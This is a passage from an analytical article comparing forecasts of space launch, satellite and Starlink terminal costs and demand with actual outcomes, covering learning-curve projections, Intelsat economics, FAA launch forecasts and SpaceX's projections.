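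Terzi and Nicoli also ran scenarios with slower and faster payload growth. In the most cautious one, which extrapolates statistically from past payload, cost still falls by 75% by 2040, to about $970 per kilogram. All the scenarios use the same learning rate, so they test only the payload forecast. With the cautious scenario's payload and a learning rate of 21.2%, the cost in 2040 would be about $2,800 per kilogram.

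The forecast depends heavily on projected payload, as a comparison with its earlier version shows. In 2024 Terzi and Nicoli projected $1,260 per kilogram in 2040 in their central scenario, more than four times the figure they published two years later. The two projections imply almost the same fall per doubling of cumulative payload, about 62%. (The rate featured most prominently in the 2024 paper was again much lower, at 32.7%.) Nearly all of the difference comes from cumulative payload in 2040, which they put at 89,000 tonnes in the first version and about 270,000 in the second. Even the most optimistic scenario in the 2024 paper reached only 128,000 tonnes and $761 per kilogram.

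In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google's researchers acknowledge the same dependence on demand. They consider sustained growth unlikely unless companies other than SpaceX deploy large constellations.

### What the hindcast found

When Terzi and Nicoli tested their method on 2015 to 2025, its cost forecasts were generally too high. The best version, which assumed that payload would keep growing at its 30-year average rate, stayed within the model's margin of error until 2023. They conclude that their projections for 2040 are, if anything, conservative.

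Data from their two papers allow a rough version of this test using the known payload. The average cost in 2015 was $9,338 per kilogram. Cumulative payload then grew from about 22,000 to 40,000 tonnes, or 0.87 doublings.

| Fall per doubling | Predicted cost in 2025 | Predicted cost divided by actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 21.2% | $7,600 | 2.0 |
| 44% | $5,600 | 1.5 |
| 62% | $4,000 | 1.0 |

A forecaster in 2015 who applied the learning rate for the whole period would have been too pessimistic by a factor of two, even with perfect knowledge of future payload. This is evidence that past averages missed the recent fall in costs. It may not be evidence of a lasting bias, because the test covers only the decade in which SpaceX began reusing boosters. A forecast made the same way in the early 1970s would have been too optimistic.

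The hindcast does not validate the 62% slope either. The slope matches the 2025 cost in the table because it is an estimate from data that include those years. A forecaster in 2015 would have had only six annual averages since the 2010 break, and might not have known that there had been a break. A fair test would have to use costs after 2025.

The 2024 paper allows one small test of that kind. Its central forecast for 2025 was $4,161 per kilogram, 8% higher than the $3,868 in the later dataset. But the average had already fallen to $3,961 in 2023, so assuming no change from then would have been more accurate. One year of data is not enough to show which method forecasts better.

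The main difficulty is that "forecasting at moments of structural break is very hard in general", as Terzi told Choi. Terzi and coauthors mostly discuss how a break could make their cost forecasts too high, because growth in payload has accelerated to 31% a year since 2020. It could also make them too low, if the steep fall in costs since 2010 was a temporary effect of replacing older rockets.

### Experience within one rocket programme

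Su and colleagues studied what a launch company gains by flying the same rocket again. In their model of American government launches from 2002 to 2023, a company also gradually loses its experience if it stops flying.

Their best-supported result is that experience makes rockets more reliable. The researchers used 1,934 government launches worldwide between 1985 and 2024, of which 96.3% succeeded. They measured experience by the number of times the same rocket family had flown in the previous two years. Doubling that number raised the chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points, which cut failures by around a third. For the 122 launches of Atlas V and Delta IV, the predicted number of failures drops from 3.7 to 2.6.

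Governments might have given their riskiest missions to unusual, rarely flown rockets, which would make experience look more useful than it is. When the researchers added a model of how governments choose rockets, the estimate hardly changed.

Reliability can be worth more to a customer than a lower launch price. Su and colleagues cite a cost of about $500 million for an early GPS III navigation satellite and $65 million for its Falcon 9 launch. They estimate that the government would pay $25 million more for a typical launch if the rocket had twice as much experience. That is surprisingly high, since 1.3% of a $500 million satellite is only $6.5 million. The government may place a high value on avoiding delays and lost military capability, or the estimate may include other advantages of established rockets. Cost per kilogram does not include these benefits.

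The evidence on cost is much weaker. The researchers had no data on what launches cost the companies, so they could not estimate a learning rate. They instead assumed that cost falls by 15% when experience doubles, a figure NASA had reported for aerospace manufacturing. A version of the model with no cost learning matched the observed launches and prices about equally well. They preferred the 15% version because the industry believes that experience lowers costs, so their results do not independently confirm a 15% learning rate.

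The researchers also assumed that a company with no launches loses half its experience in a year, as staff leave and skills fade. They chose this rate of forgetting to approximate their two-year measure of experience.

Forgetting changes the long-run forecast considerably. Suppose a company launches ten times a year and its costs fall by 15% per doubling of experience. If it forgets nothing, its experience grows from 10 launches after the first year to 100 after the tenth, and its costs fall by about 42%. If it loses half its experience each year before adding ten more launches, its experience levels off at 20, and its costs stop falling after a 15% drop unless it launches more often. If it then stops launching for two years, its experience drops to 5, and the next launch costs 38% more.

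The ordinary form of Wright's law doesn't account for forgetting, because it uses cumulative production, which never goes down. Forecasts that ignore forgetting will be too optimistic about rockets that fly rarely or at a constant rate. Forgetting has probably mattered little so far for Falcon 9, whose flight rate rose almost every year.

The model cannot show whether Falcon 9 is still getting cheaper. To keep the calculations manageable, Su and colleagues gave each rocket one of four experience levels, from 1 to 15, and normally kept Falcon 9 at the top level from 2017. Cost falls by 47% from the lowest level to the highest, and further launches have no effect. The model can therefore describe how costs fall as a new rocket gains experience, but it doesn't support a forecast that they will keep falling over hundreds more flights.

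Experience also does not guarantee lower prices. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance, and American regulators accepted the merger because pooled experience would make the rockets more reliable. The average price the government paid then rose from about $8,200 per kilogram of capacity in 2002–2006 to $11,000 in 2007–2016, in 2010 dollars. In a learning curve fitted to these prices, costs would appear to rise with experience. Su and colleagues conclude that the merger still benefited the government, because the gain in reliability outweighed the higher prices.

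### The Shuttle's external tank

Production records would give the most direct evidence of learning, but they are scarce for rockets. According to *Appendix A* of a history of the Saturn rockets, NASA did not collect the costs of individual Saturn IB and Saturn V vehicles because it modified them so much for different missions. Even a long-running series may not be one product. *Delta vehicle improvements* (Goss, 1973) describes the 14 major configuration changes the Delta rocket had gone through by 1973, along with its cost per mission. A more powerful version can cost more per launch and less per kilogram, and neither change would measure how much the factory had learned from repetition.

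The Space Shuttle's external tank is a better case, because NASA discarded one on every flight and had to keep building more. The original plan was for 445 flights at 60 a year. According to NASA (2015), engineers therefore designed the tank to be made cheaply in large numbers. NASA also reports that the first contract, in 1973, covered six flight tanks, and later ones covered 136 over the life of the programme.

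In October 2000 NASA ordered 35 tanks from Lockheed Martin for $1.15 billion, or about $33 million each, at a rate of eight a year. It later slowed production to at least six a year and extended the contract by about two years. SpaceNews reported that this added $341 million to the cost of the same 35 tanks. The cost per tank rose by 30%, to about $43 million, without adjusting for inflation. The contract also covered running the factory, which NASA had to pay for no matter how slowly it produced tanks.

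A learning curve would have missed this increase, because every new tank still added to the maker's experience. It would have captured only the savings lost by building fewer tanks overall. At a learning rate of 15%, the 136th tank costs about 32% more than the 445th would have. Slowing the production line by a quarter raised the cost of a tank by about the same percentage.

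## Satellites and user terminals: estimates compared with results

Besides the launch, a satellite operator has to pay for the satellites and the ground antennas that communicate with them, each with its own cost history. Cost per kilogram is a poor guide to a satellite's value, because customers are buying telephone calls or internet capacity. A satellite can cost more than the one it replaces and still make each call much cheaper.

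COMSAT, a private American company authorised by a 1962 law, set out to build a global satellite telephone network. From 1964 it managed the first commercial communications satellites for their owner, the international consortium Intelsat. COMSAT's *Report to the President and the Congress for the Calendar Year 1968* (1969) gives the investment per circuit-year (one two-way telephone circuit available for one year) for four generations of these satellites. In the table, the investment per satellite is that figure multiplied by the number of circuits and the design life.

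| Satellite | Circuits | Design life | Weight in orbit | Investment per satellite | Per kilogram | Per circuit-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird (1965) | 240 | 1.5 years | 39 kg | $5.5 million | $143,000 | $15,300 |
| Intelsat II (1966–67) | 240 | 3 years | 86 kg | $6.0 million | $70,000 | $8,400 |
| Intelsat III (1968–69) | 1,200 | 5 years | 146 kg | $8.7 million | $60,000 | $1,450 |
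| Intelsat IV (planned for 1971–73) | 6,000 on average | 7 years | 544 kg | $21 million | $39,000 | $500 |

These figures seem to include the launch. In 1965 Time reported that COMSAT had invested $3.0 million in Early Bird and paid NASA $3.3 million to launch it, a total slightly above the $5.5 million in the table.

Between Early Bird and Intelsat III, the investment per satellite rose by 58%, the investment per kilogram fell by 58%, and the investment per circuit-year fell by 91%. Intelsat III had five times as many circuits and a design life more than three times as long.

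Much of the extra capacity came from a better antenna. Early Bird's antenna radiated in a ring around the satellite, so most of the signal missed the Earth. Intelsat III's antenna stayed pointed at the Earth. The satellite had about four times Early Bird's electrical power, but its signal was as strong as if it had fifteen times the transmitting power. The fall in cost is not a learning curve, because each Intelsat generation was a new design and COMSAT bought only a few of each.

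COMSAT's figures assume that each satellite lasts exactly its design life and that customers use every circuit. Early Bird outlasted its design life, with 42 months of commercial service and no failures by the end of 1968. Over that time, its cost per circuit-year was about $6,600, so COMSAT's figure of $15,300 was 2.3 times too high. But some capacity went unused at first, with COMSAT leasing only 73 circuits at the end of 1966, when Early Bird was the only fully operational satellite.

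The forecast of $500 per circuit-year for Intelsat IV looks optimistic. COMSAT had ordered four flight satellites and a prototype for about $72 million, or $18 million per flight satellite. That leaves only $3 million of the $21 million investment for a launch, less than NASA had charged for Early Bird, although Intelsat IV needed a much larger rocket. COMSAT may have left development or test equipment out of its figure. The number of circuits was also uncertain, ranging from 3,000 to 10,000 depending on how the antennas were used. With 3,000 circuits, the same investment comes to $1,000 per circuit-year.

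### Estimates for the first global system

In 1960, before anyone had settled on a design for a global satellite system, AT&T told American regulators that 50 satellites and their ground stations would cost $170 million, according to Science News' *Science Past from the issue of October 22, 1960* (1960). The satellites made up $100 million of this, or $2 million each. That is two-thirds of what COMSAT paid for Early Bird excluding launch, and a third of the cost including launch. AT&T therefore underestimated the cost of a satellite, but a global system needed far fewer than 50.

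Two later estimates were both for $200 million, but they covered different things. COMSAT raised about that much by selling shares in 1964. According to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, people considered this enough for a system of dozens of satellites in medium orbits, a few thousand miles up. The other estimate is in Intelsat's founding treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The members based their contributions on a figure of $200 million for designing, building and establishing the satellites and their control facilities. They also agreed to hold a special conference if the total was going to exceed $300 million, so they evidently thought a large overrun was possible.

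By early 1969, COMSAT had launched or scheduled ten satellites to complete the first global system: Early Bird, four Intelsat IIs and five Intelsat IIIs. At COMSAT's figures for investment per satellite, shown in the table, the ten come to roughly $73 million.

The Intelsat IIIs may have cost more than that. COMSAT had insured against repeated launch failures for $4.57 million each, which it described as about 75% of its share of a satellite and launch. Its share of Intelsat was 61% at first and could not fall below 50.6%, according to the Office of Telecommunications Management's *United States of America Contributions to the Growth of Communications Satellite Technology* (1968). Each Intelsat III and its launch therefore cost $10 million to $12 million in full. With the higher figure, and Time's figure for Early Bird, the total for the ten satellites rises to about $91 million.

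Dividing the $200 million estimate by these totals gives scores of 2.2 to 2.7. The true score was lower, because the estimate also covered research and control facilities, and applied to the whole period before a permanent agreement replaced the treaty. During that period, Intelsat also ordered its fourth generation of satellites for $72 million, which brings the total to between $145 million and $163 million before any of them had flown. The estimate was probably too pessimistic for the first global system, but not far from what Intelsat spent or committed in its early years.

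### How the choice of orbit changed the cost

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of orbit. A satellite in medium orbit moves across the sky, so a ground station needs another to take over when it sets, and a global system needs many. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit above the equator keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so it stays over one place, and three of them can cover most of the inhabited world.

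When the members signed the treaty, COMSAT had not chosen between the two. American officials expected a decision in September 1965 and were discussing 24 medium-orbit satellites as one option, according to papers in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. At Early Bird's cost of $6.3 million each, including a separate launch, 24 satellites would have cost about $151 million. With research and control facilities, the total could easily have approached $200 million. This is only a rough check, because medium-orbit satellites might have been cheaper, especially if several had shared a rocket.

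In December 1965, COMSAT planned to cover the world with one geosynchronous satellite over each of the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, and to launch more as satellites failed or traffic grew (COMSAT 1965). The treaty's estimate was too high mainly because it had to allow for a much larger system.

Planners had good reason to keep the medium-orbit option open. Hughes Aircraft, which was trying to sell geosynchronous satellites, told U.S. Congress hearings in 1962 that it had favoured them since 1959. The Defense Department cancelled its own geosynchronous project, Advent, that year. Whalen attributes the cancellation to a complex satellite, a late rocket and cost overruns, and writes that people saw it as the end for geosynchronous satellites generally. Hughes succeeded with a simpler, lighter satellite that spun to stay steady. More ambitious government satellites could still go badly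 over budget. According to GAO, the Navy's FLTSATCOM later overran its development cost by more than 200%.

The schedule was too optimistic. The treaty set a goal of basic global coverage by late 1967, and in December 1965 COMSAT expected it in early 1968. Intelsat achieved it in July 1969, more than a year and a half after the treaty's goal, though the system cost its members less than they had planned.

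### What users paid for a circuit

The price of a satellite circuit fell much more slowly than the investment needed to provide it. COMSAT charged telephone companies $4,200 a month for its half of a circuit between the United States and Europe when service began in 1965, and $3,800 at the end of 1968, a cut of about 10%. Investment per circuit-year had fallen by 45% between Early Bird and Intelsat II. Intelsat III had only just entered service, so customers could not yet have benefited from its much lower cost.

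The telephone companies cut their own charges by more. A leased line from New York to the middle of the Atlantic cost $10,000 a month before Early Bird and $6,000 by August 1968. Satellites may have contributed to the cut by competing with undersea cables, but COMSAT's figures are not enough to separate that effect from other causes.

Costs and prices were still diverging two decades later. Pelton, in *INTELSAT*, written around 1984, reports that the yearly cost of capacity in orbit had fallen by a factor of close to 100 since 1965, while Intelsat's charges had fallen by a factor of about 20 after inflation. Pelton worked for Intelsat and was defending it against critics, but the comparison does not flatter it. Over 19 years, these are falls of about 22% and 15% a year. (Pelton does not specify whether the cost figure allows for inflation. If it does not, the real fall in cost was larger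 still.)

By then Intelsat's charge was typically 8% or less of what the final customer paid for a circuit. The rest went to ground stations, land lines and telephone companies, so even free satellites would typically have cut the customer's bill by no more than 8%.

### Moving costs from the satellite to the ground

A satellite with a weak signal needs a large antenna on the ground. In 1965 COMSAT put the cost of a station with an 85-foot antenna at $3 million, or up to about $6 million with permanent buildings and roads. At those prices, the 20 standard antennas in service at the end of 1968 would have cost $60 million to $120 million, about as much as the satellites cost. Countries mostly paid for their own stations, so Intelsat's $200 million estimate did not include them.

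Smaller antennas were possible, but they used more of the satellite's capacity. COMSAT calculated that each channel to the 30-foot antennas on ships supporting the Apollo programme needed about 16 times as much spending on satellites as a channel to an 85-foot station. Large antennas were cheaper when there were only a few stations. For a television service with many receivers, a more powerful satellite and 30-foot antennas made more sense. COMSAT estimated that receive-only antennas of that size would cost $100,000 to $150,000 each.

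As satellites became more powerful and more expensive, ground equipment became much cheaper, and that is where most of the saving occurred. Whalen reports that early ground stations cost as much as $10 million in 1960 dollars, while a typical 15-foot antenna cost $30,000 in 1990 dollars.

Starlink moved some of the difficulty back to the customer's antenna. SpaceX's satellites fly in low orbits and cross a customer's sky within minutes, so the antenna has to follow one satellite and then switch to the next. SpaceX also needs many more satellites. De Selding reported in *SpaceX* that the company had 1,320 satellites of its first operational version in orbit in April 2021, each weighing 260 kg.

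According to Inverse, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2021 that the company had dealt with almost every element of Starlink's cost before starting the service, except the customer's terminal. That implies the satellites had met SpaceX's own cost goals, but Shotwell gave no figure for them. Any further fall in the cost of Starlink's capacity will depend partly on launch. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* reports that SpaceX needs Starship to deploy its next satellites, V3, so a delay to the rocket would also delay them.

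### The cost of a Starlink terminal

Starlink's user terminal is a better test of forecasts than its satellites, because both SpaceX and outsiders gave figures for its cost. The terminal is a phased array, a flat antenna made up of many small elements. Its electronics can redirect the beam almost instantly, without moving the antenna, by adjusting the timing of the signal at each element.

In *Does the Circle Close for Starlink?*, the consulting firm Analysys Mason put the cost of a Starlink terminal at more than $2,000, which it described as the low end of the consensus. According to the firm, an ordinary satellite dish costs less than $50. The dish is far simpler because it can stay fixed on one geosynchronous satellite.

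An unnamed source told Business Insider that SpaceX had agreed to buy a million terminals for about $2,400 each. Coverage Critic, a website that reviews telecoms services, was unsure how seriously to take the claim and suggested that the millionth terminal might cost well under $2,400 to make.

SpaceX has since given its own figures:

| Date | Cost to make a terminal | Price to a household | Loss per terminal |
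|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | About $3,000 | $499 | About $2,500 |
| Early 2021 | About $1,300 to $1,500 | $499 | About $800 to $1,000 |
| September 2023 | Less than $599, as reported | $599 | None |

The last row is less certain than it looks. *SpaceX no longer taking losses to produce Starlink satellite antennas* (2023) reported that Jonathan Hofeller, a SpaceX vice president, told a conference in September 2023 that the company was no longer subsidising terminals. Forrester (2023), in *Starlink terminal costs coming down*, took this to mean that a terminal cost SpaceX less than the $599 households paid. That is the natural reading, but Hofeller gave no cost in the quoted remark. SpaceX also sold antennas to airlines, ships and other demanding customers for $2,500 to $150,000 with service, so he could conceivably have meant all terminals taken together.

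If Forrester's reading is right, the cost fell by at least 80% in three years while the price rose by 20%. A researcher with only the retail price would conclude that terminals had become more expensive. SpaceX could sell them at a loss because it expected to recover the money from subscriptions. At $99 a month, subscription payments took about 25 months to cover the original loss of $2,500, ignoring all other costs of providing the service. When a terminal cost $1,300, they took about eight months to cover the smaller loss.

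### Who forecast the terminal's cost correctly

Analysys Mason's $2,000 estimate was lower than SpaceX's actual cost in October 2020, for a score of about 0.7. The same estimate scores 1.3 to 1.5 against the cost in early 2021, and more than 3 against the 2023 cost of below $599. The outside experts were therefore not too pessimistic about the first terminals, and were wrong only if they expected the cost to stay the same.

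For an investor, that was still a serious mistake. Analysys Mason counted $5,500 of revenue per customer over three years, including a $1,400 government subsidy. A $2,000 terminal would take 36% of that revenue, and a $599 terminal only 11%. The sceptics were right that low orbits require a much more expensive antenna, since even $599 is at least twelve times the cost of an ordinary dish. But a service that charges around $100 a month could afford the difference.

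SpaceX's own forecasts were closer. In April 2021 Shotwell expected a terminal's cost to fall to a few hundred dollars within one or two years, according to Teslarati. If that means $300 to $500, and the cost in September 2023 was just under $599, the score (forecast divided by actual cost) is about 0.5 to 0.8. If the cost was already well below $599, the forecast was about right. Shotwell also said in 2021 that the terminals due later that year would cost roughly half as much as the current ones, and that SpaceX thought it could then halve the cost again. Starting from $1,300, the cost would fall to about $650 and then $325. The 2023 reports support a fall to $650 or less, but not by the end of 2021, and they do not show whether the cost reached $325.

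SpaceX had an advantage in making these forecasts because it knew which parts it was about to redesign, while outsiders knew only a product that had never sold cheaply to households. SpaceX also controlled what it disclosed and had more reason to announce progress than setbacks. All the cost figures come from its executives or from reporters' interpretations of what they said.

### Why terminals became cheaper

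Redesign clearly helped lower the cost of the terminals. Shotwell said one new version had saved about $200 per terminal, and Hofeller credited repeated changes to how SpaceX made them. The cost halved within about six months of the first customer trials, which is unusually fast for a factory that is only gaining practice at making the same product.

Volume probably helped too, although SpaceX has not published a breakdown. A phased array needs electronics for many elements, so its cost depends heavily on the price of chips. Designing a chip and setting up a production line are mostly one-time costs. As an illustration, $200 million of such costs would add $2,000 per terminal if spread over 100,000 terminals, but $200 if spread over a million. Some of the early fall in cost may therefore reflect how SpaceX spread its fixed costs.

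This also made the forecast depend on demand, as with the Space Shuttle. A company expecting 50,000 customers could not have justified the same investment in custom parts and machinery. Starlink had 2.3 million subscribers in 2023 and 10.3 million by March 2026, according to Via Satellite. One terminal for each of those 10.3 million subscribers would cost about $31 billion at $3,000 each, or about $6 billion at $599.

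Subscriber numbers do not provide a learning rate, however, because they leave out terminals that SpaceX has replaced or not yet sold, and a single customer may use several. The cost figures are also for different designs, and the last one is only an upper limit. A learning rate calculated from these numbers would depend mostly on a guess about how many terminals SpaceX had made when each cost $3,000.

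## Demand and investment forecasts compared with results

Most forecasts of cheap space hardware, like SpaceX's for its Starlink terminals, depend on many customers buying it, because production usually has to grow for costs to fall. If too few do, the forecast can fail even if the engineers deliver everything they promised.

Suppose a product's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. A company that expects five doublings will forecast a cost of 0.8⁵, or 33% of the starting level. If it sells enough for only two doublings, the cost falls to 0.8², or 64%. The company had the learning rate exactly right, but its forecast was about half the actual cost. Wright's law links the two errors:

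forecast cost / actual cost = (forecast volume / actual volume)^(−b)

Volume here means growth in cumulative production, and b is about 0.32 at a 20% learning rate. The company expected five doublings, which would multiply cumulative production by 32, but got two, which multiply it by 4. It therefore overestimated volume by a factor of eight and underestimated cost by a factor of two.

Overestimating demand makes forecasts of cost per flight too low, because fixed costs are spread over fewer flights than planned. For the Shuttle, an eightfold shortfall in flights multiplied the fixed cost per flight by eight. Critics of reusable boosters made the opposite error with SpaceX, overestimating the cost per flight because they did not foresee how often it would fly.

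### The launch forecasts of the late 1990s

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, has published forecasts of demand for them since 1994. In the late 1990s several companies planned large satellite constellations in low orbits, and the forecasts rose quickly. *1998 LEO Commercial Market Projections* projected 1,044 satellites over ten years in its main scenario, twice as many as the previous year's forecast. *1999 Commercial Space Transportation Forecasts* spread the launches out differently but still predicted a boom. *2010 Commercial Space Transportation Forecasts* later listed the actual launches. The table covers commercial launches to non-geosynchronous orbits.

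| Year | Forecast in May 1998 | Forecast in May 1999 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 19 | – | 19 |
| 1999 | 13 | 27 | 18 |
| 2000 | 14 | 21 | 9 |
| 2001 | 28 | 12 | 4 |
| 2002 | 59 | 20 | 4 |
| 2003 | 45 | 35 | 4 |
| 2004 | 25 | 32 | 2 |
| 2005 | 36 | 36 | 3 |
| 2006 | 40 | 36 | 5 |
| 2007 | 30 | 29 | 12 |
| 2008 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| 2009 | 33 | 22 | 5 |
| Total, 1999–2009 | 353 | 294 | 76 |

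For 1999 to 2009, the first forecast was 4.6 times the actual number of launches, and the second was 3.9 times. The 1998 forecast was slightly too low for its first two years, when companies were launching satellites they had already ordered. For 2000 to 2009, it was almost six times the actual number.

Communications constellations accounted for nearly all of the shortfall. In its 1998 forecast, the FAA expected 482 broadband satellites by 2009, but only one, a test satellite, was launched. It also expected 351 satellites for mobile telephones, against 123 launched, and 244 for short data messages, against 37. For Earth observation and foreign science, which had no ambitious business plans behind them, the FAA expected 69 satellites and about 100 were launched, although the later count used a slightly broader category.

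The FAA's method made this kind of error likely. The agency first judged which constellations companies would probably launch, then used the companies' own plans for them "without providing any subjective filtering of the data". It explicitly did not assess whether a constellation would attract enough customers to prosper. But it assumed that each company would replace all its satellites when they wore out, which a company without customers could not afford. On this basis, the FAA expected 148 new mobile-telephone satellites in 2005 and 2006, but none flew.

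Forecasts for geosynchronous orbit were more accurate. In 1999 an industry committee working with the FAA expected 25 commercial launches to that orbit in 2009, and 18 took place. For all other orbits, the forecast for 2009 was 22 launches, and 5 took place.

The FAA soon began to cut its forecasts. In May 1999 it forecast a combined 55 launches to all orbits for that year, and 36 took place. FAA (2000) lowered the expected average through 2010 from 51 launches a year to 41.4. After several constellation companies went bankrupt, the FAA reduced its most optimistic case for the next decade from 685 spacecraft to 252, according to Spaceflight Now's *Report forecasts decline in commercial launch market*.

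Forecasts were still too high after the boom ended. Nathan Boll, Michael Sloan and Erika Solem checked the forecasts from 1995 to 2017 in a George Washington University project, which the university's Space Policy Institute (2017) announced. According to New Space Economy's (2026) summary of their results, even the forecasts for the year already under way were too high every year from 1998 to 2015, by about 40% on average.

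Delays explain part of that 40%. The FAA said in 2010 that most satellites that missed their planned launch year flew later, and that owners had cancelled only a few. Predicting a launch too early is a smaller error than predicting demand that never appears. Boll, Sloan and Solem proposed correcting the forecasts for their past bias. Their correction changed the FAA's forecast for 2017 from 40 launches to a range of 20 to 27.

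Lowering the FAA's forecasts to allow for their usual optimism works only while the market stays the same. In 2015 the FAA expected ten launches to non-geosynchronous orbits in 2023, none of them for commercial telecommunications, according to Advanced Television's *Space industry forecasts far from perfect*. SpaceX alone made almost 100 launches in 2023, mostly to those orbits. The comparison is loose, because the FAA mainly counted launches that rival companies could bid for, and many of SpaceX's flights carried its own satellites. Still, lowering the forecast of ten would have made it less accurate.

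New Space Economy describes the same reversal in the FAA's other forecasts, which were lower than actual activity in the early 2020s. The agency now expects rapid growth again. David reports that in the FAA's latest high forecast, launches and re-entries rise from more than 200 a year to more than 500 by 2036.

### Iridium, Globalstar and Teledesic

Three companies were behind much of the 1990s boom. Iridium and Globalstar sold telephone calls through satellites in low orbits, and Teledesic planned to sell broadband. In 1998 the FAA estimated that a telephone constellation would cost $1.3 billion to $5 billion and a broadband constellation $5 billion to $15 billion. A typical business plan for satellite telephones projected three million subscribers per company by 2002. Some estimates for the whole market went as high as 42 million.

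Iridium began service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, with at most a few tens of thousands of customers. Globalstar filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Teledesic planned to launch 288 satellites plus spares starting in 2001, but it abandoned the plan in 2002 after flying one test satellite.

Iridium and Globalstar mainly misjudged how many customers they would get. Both companies built and launched their constellations, and new owners kept Iridium's running after the bankruptcy. A $5 billion system, at the top of the FAA's range, costs about $1,700 per subscriber with three million subscribers and about $167,000 with 30,000. Halving the system's cost would have reduced the second figure to about $83,000, which is still far too high. With three million subscribers, a 50% overrun would have added only about $830 per subscriber.

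Ordinary mobile phones took most of the customers expected for satellite phones. The FAA had treated mobile networks' double-digit growth and more than 100 million subscribers as evidence of strong demand for satellite calls. It acknowledged that satellites could not compete on price or quality in densely populated areas, but ground networks later spread to most of the places where business travellers wanted to make calls.

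Teledesic's cost forecast can't be checked against results, because the company never built the system. Its idea of the market was reasonable but early. SpaceX began deploying Starlink in 2019, about 18 years after Teledesic had planned to start, and now sells broadband from low orbit to more than ten million subscribers. This didn't help Teledesic's investors, who would have had to fund the company throughout that delay.

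The excitement may have had some lasting benefit. *Old Space, New Space* (Gaetani and Whalley, 2026) finds that the largest surge in American space patents came in the 1990s, as new commercial satellite markets opened up. Established aerospace companies filed most of these patents. The paper's data cannot show whether the forecasts caused the surge, or whether the patents later made Starlink cheaper.

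Rockets also became more expensive because the forecast satellite constellations were not built, and the Atlas V and Delta IV lost the commercial launches that were expected to cover part of their fixed costs.

### Small rockets and the listings of 2021

The January 2018 industry briefing *Small Launchers and US Industry Competitiveness* compared the 1998 and 1999 forecasts with actual launches to warn that strong forecasts do not guarantee success. Investors were then funding another boom, this time in rockets for small satellites. Researcher Erik Kulu's database listed about 30 small rockets in 2016 and 216 by August 2025, including cancelled projects.

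Three makers of small rockets listed on the stock market in 2021 by merging with blank-cheque companies, which are shells that raise money from investors and then look for a private business to merge with. Companies in such mergers commonly published revenue projections for several years ahead. They usually avoid this in an ordinary listing because investors can sue if the projections prove wrong.

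Astra told investors that it aimed to launch almost every day by 2025. It reached orbit twice and made its last orbital attempt in 2022. Kulu (2025), in *Small Launchers*, puts Astra's value at about $2.1 billion when it listed and $10 million to $12 million when it went private again in 2024. Virgin Orbit launched its rocket six times from under the wing of a Boeing 747 and went bankrupt in 2023.

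Rocket Lab did much better. It launched its Electron rocket 16 times in 2024 and had passed 70 flights by August 2025. Since 2023, its revenue per launch has exceeded the direct cost of a launch. But in 2021 Rocket Lab told investors to expect more than $1 billion of revenue in 2026. Its revenue in 2025 was only about $600 million, much of it from satellites and their parts.

Companies that stayed private had similar trouble. Relativity Space raised over $1.3 billion and called its Terran 1 the "most pre-sold rocket in history before launch". It cancelled the rocket after a single flight in 2023 failed to reach orbit. ABL raised roughly $500 million, failed on its first launch and switched to missiles. Advance orders were weak evidence of demand, since customers would use the flights only if the rocket worked and was ready in time.

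The advertised prices also depended on frequent flights. Kulu cites a 2025 analysis by González-González and colleagues, who judged many advertised prices for rockets carrying less than 400 kg unrealistic and suggested about $15,000 per kilogram. Even that may be too low. Electron has more flights to spread its costs over than any other small rocket, yet it costs $7.5 million per flight and can carry about 300 kg to low Earth orbit, or $25,000 per kilogram.

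SpaceX's shared launches make it hard for makers of small rockets to charge more. At the 2026 rate, a 200 kg satellite can share a Falcon 9 for $1.4 million, less than a fifth of the price of an Electron. A small rocket's maker therefore has to find customers who will pay more than five times as much to choose their own orbit and date. The maker has to fly often to cut its price, but it is hard to attract enough customers for that without a lower price.

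The investors were right that the number of launches would grow. By Kulu's count, orbital launch attempts worldwide rose from 114 in 2018 to 263 in 2024, but SpaceX accounted for almost all of the increase. Even an accurate forecast of total demand is of little use for predicting one company's sales or costs.

Some forecasts of failure were also too pessimistic. In 2023 the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, an early investor in SpaceX, predicted that over 100 small-launch companies could go bankrupt within two years. Kulu could confirm more than $1 million of funding for only 64 launch companies, so probably fewer than 100 substantial businesses existed.

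### A bank's forecast for 2040

Banks also published long-range forecasts during the boom. In 2022 Citi predicted that launch costs would fall by 95%, to about $100 per kilogram, by 2040. At a steady rate, costs would fall by about 15% a year, or 28% over two years. In Terzi and Nicoli's figures, the average cost per kilogram fell by only about 2% between 2023 and 2025. Falcon 9's list price, adjusted for inflation, has also fallen only slightly since 2022.

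Launch costs are so far well above a steady path to Citi's figure. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because launch costs tend to drop sharply when a new rocket arrives, and Starship could still bring such a drop before 2040. But the slow progress since 2022 does not suggest that bank forecasts of launch costs have been too pessimistic.

### SpaceX's own projections for Starlink

SpaceX's own projections for Starlink were far too high, even though it is the most successful satellite constellation ever built.

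In a 2015 presentation, Elon Musk projected that SpaceX's satellite internet service would have more than 20 million users and almost $12 billion of revenue in 2022, according to TechSpot, citing The Wall Street Journal. Actual revenue that year was $1.4 billion, according to Fortune (2023). In January 2017 the Journal reported on another set of internal documents, with projections for 2025. Enriquez's *SpaceX Betting Big On Satellite Broadband Internet* (2017) lists over 40 million subscribers and more than $30 billion of revenue, plus about $5 billion from launches. Nextgov's *SpaceX’s Leaked Finances Show Elon Musk Is Betting Big on Satellite Internet* (2017) reports that the documents also projected more than $15 billion of profit from satellite internet.

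The 2025 subscriber count in the table comes from Via Satellite, and the revenue and profit come from SpaceX's filing. A score above 1 means the projection was optimistic.

| Quantity | Projection | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, 2022 | 20 million | 1 million | 20 |
| Starlink revenue, 2022 | $12 billion | $1.4 billion | 8.6 |
| Subscribers, 2025 | 40 million | 8.9 million | 4.5 |
| Satellite internet revenue, 2025 | $30 billion | $11.4 billion | 2.6 |
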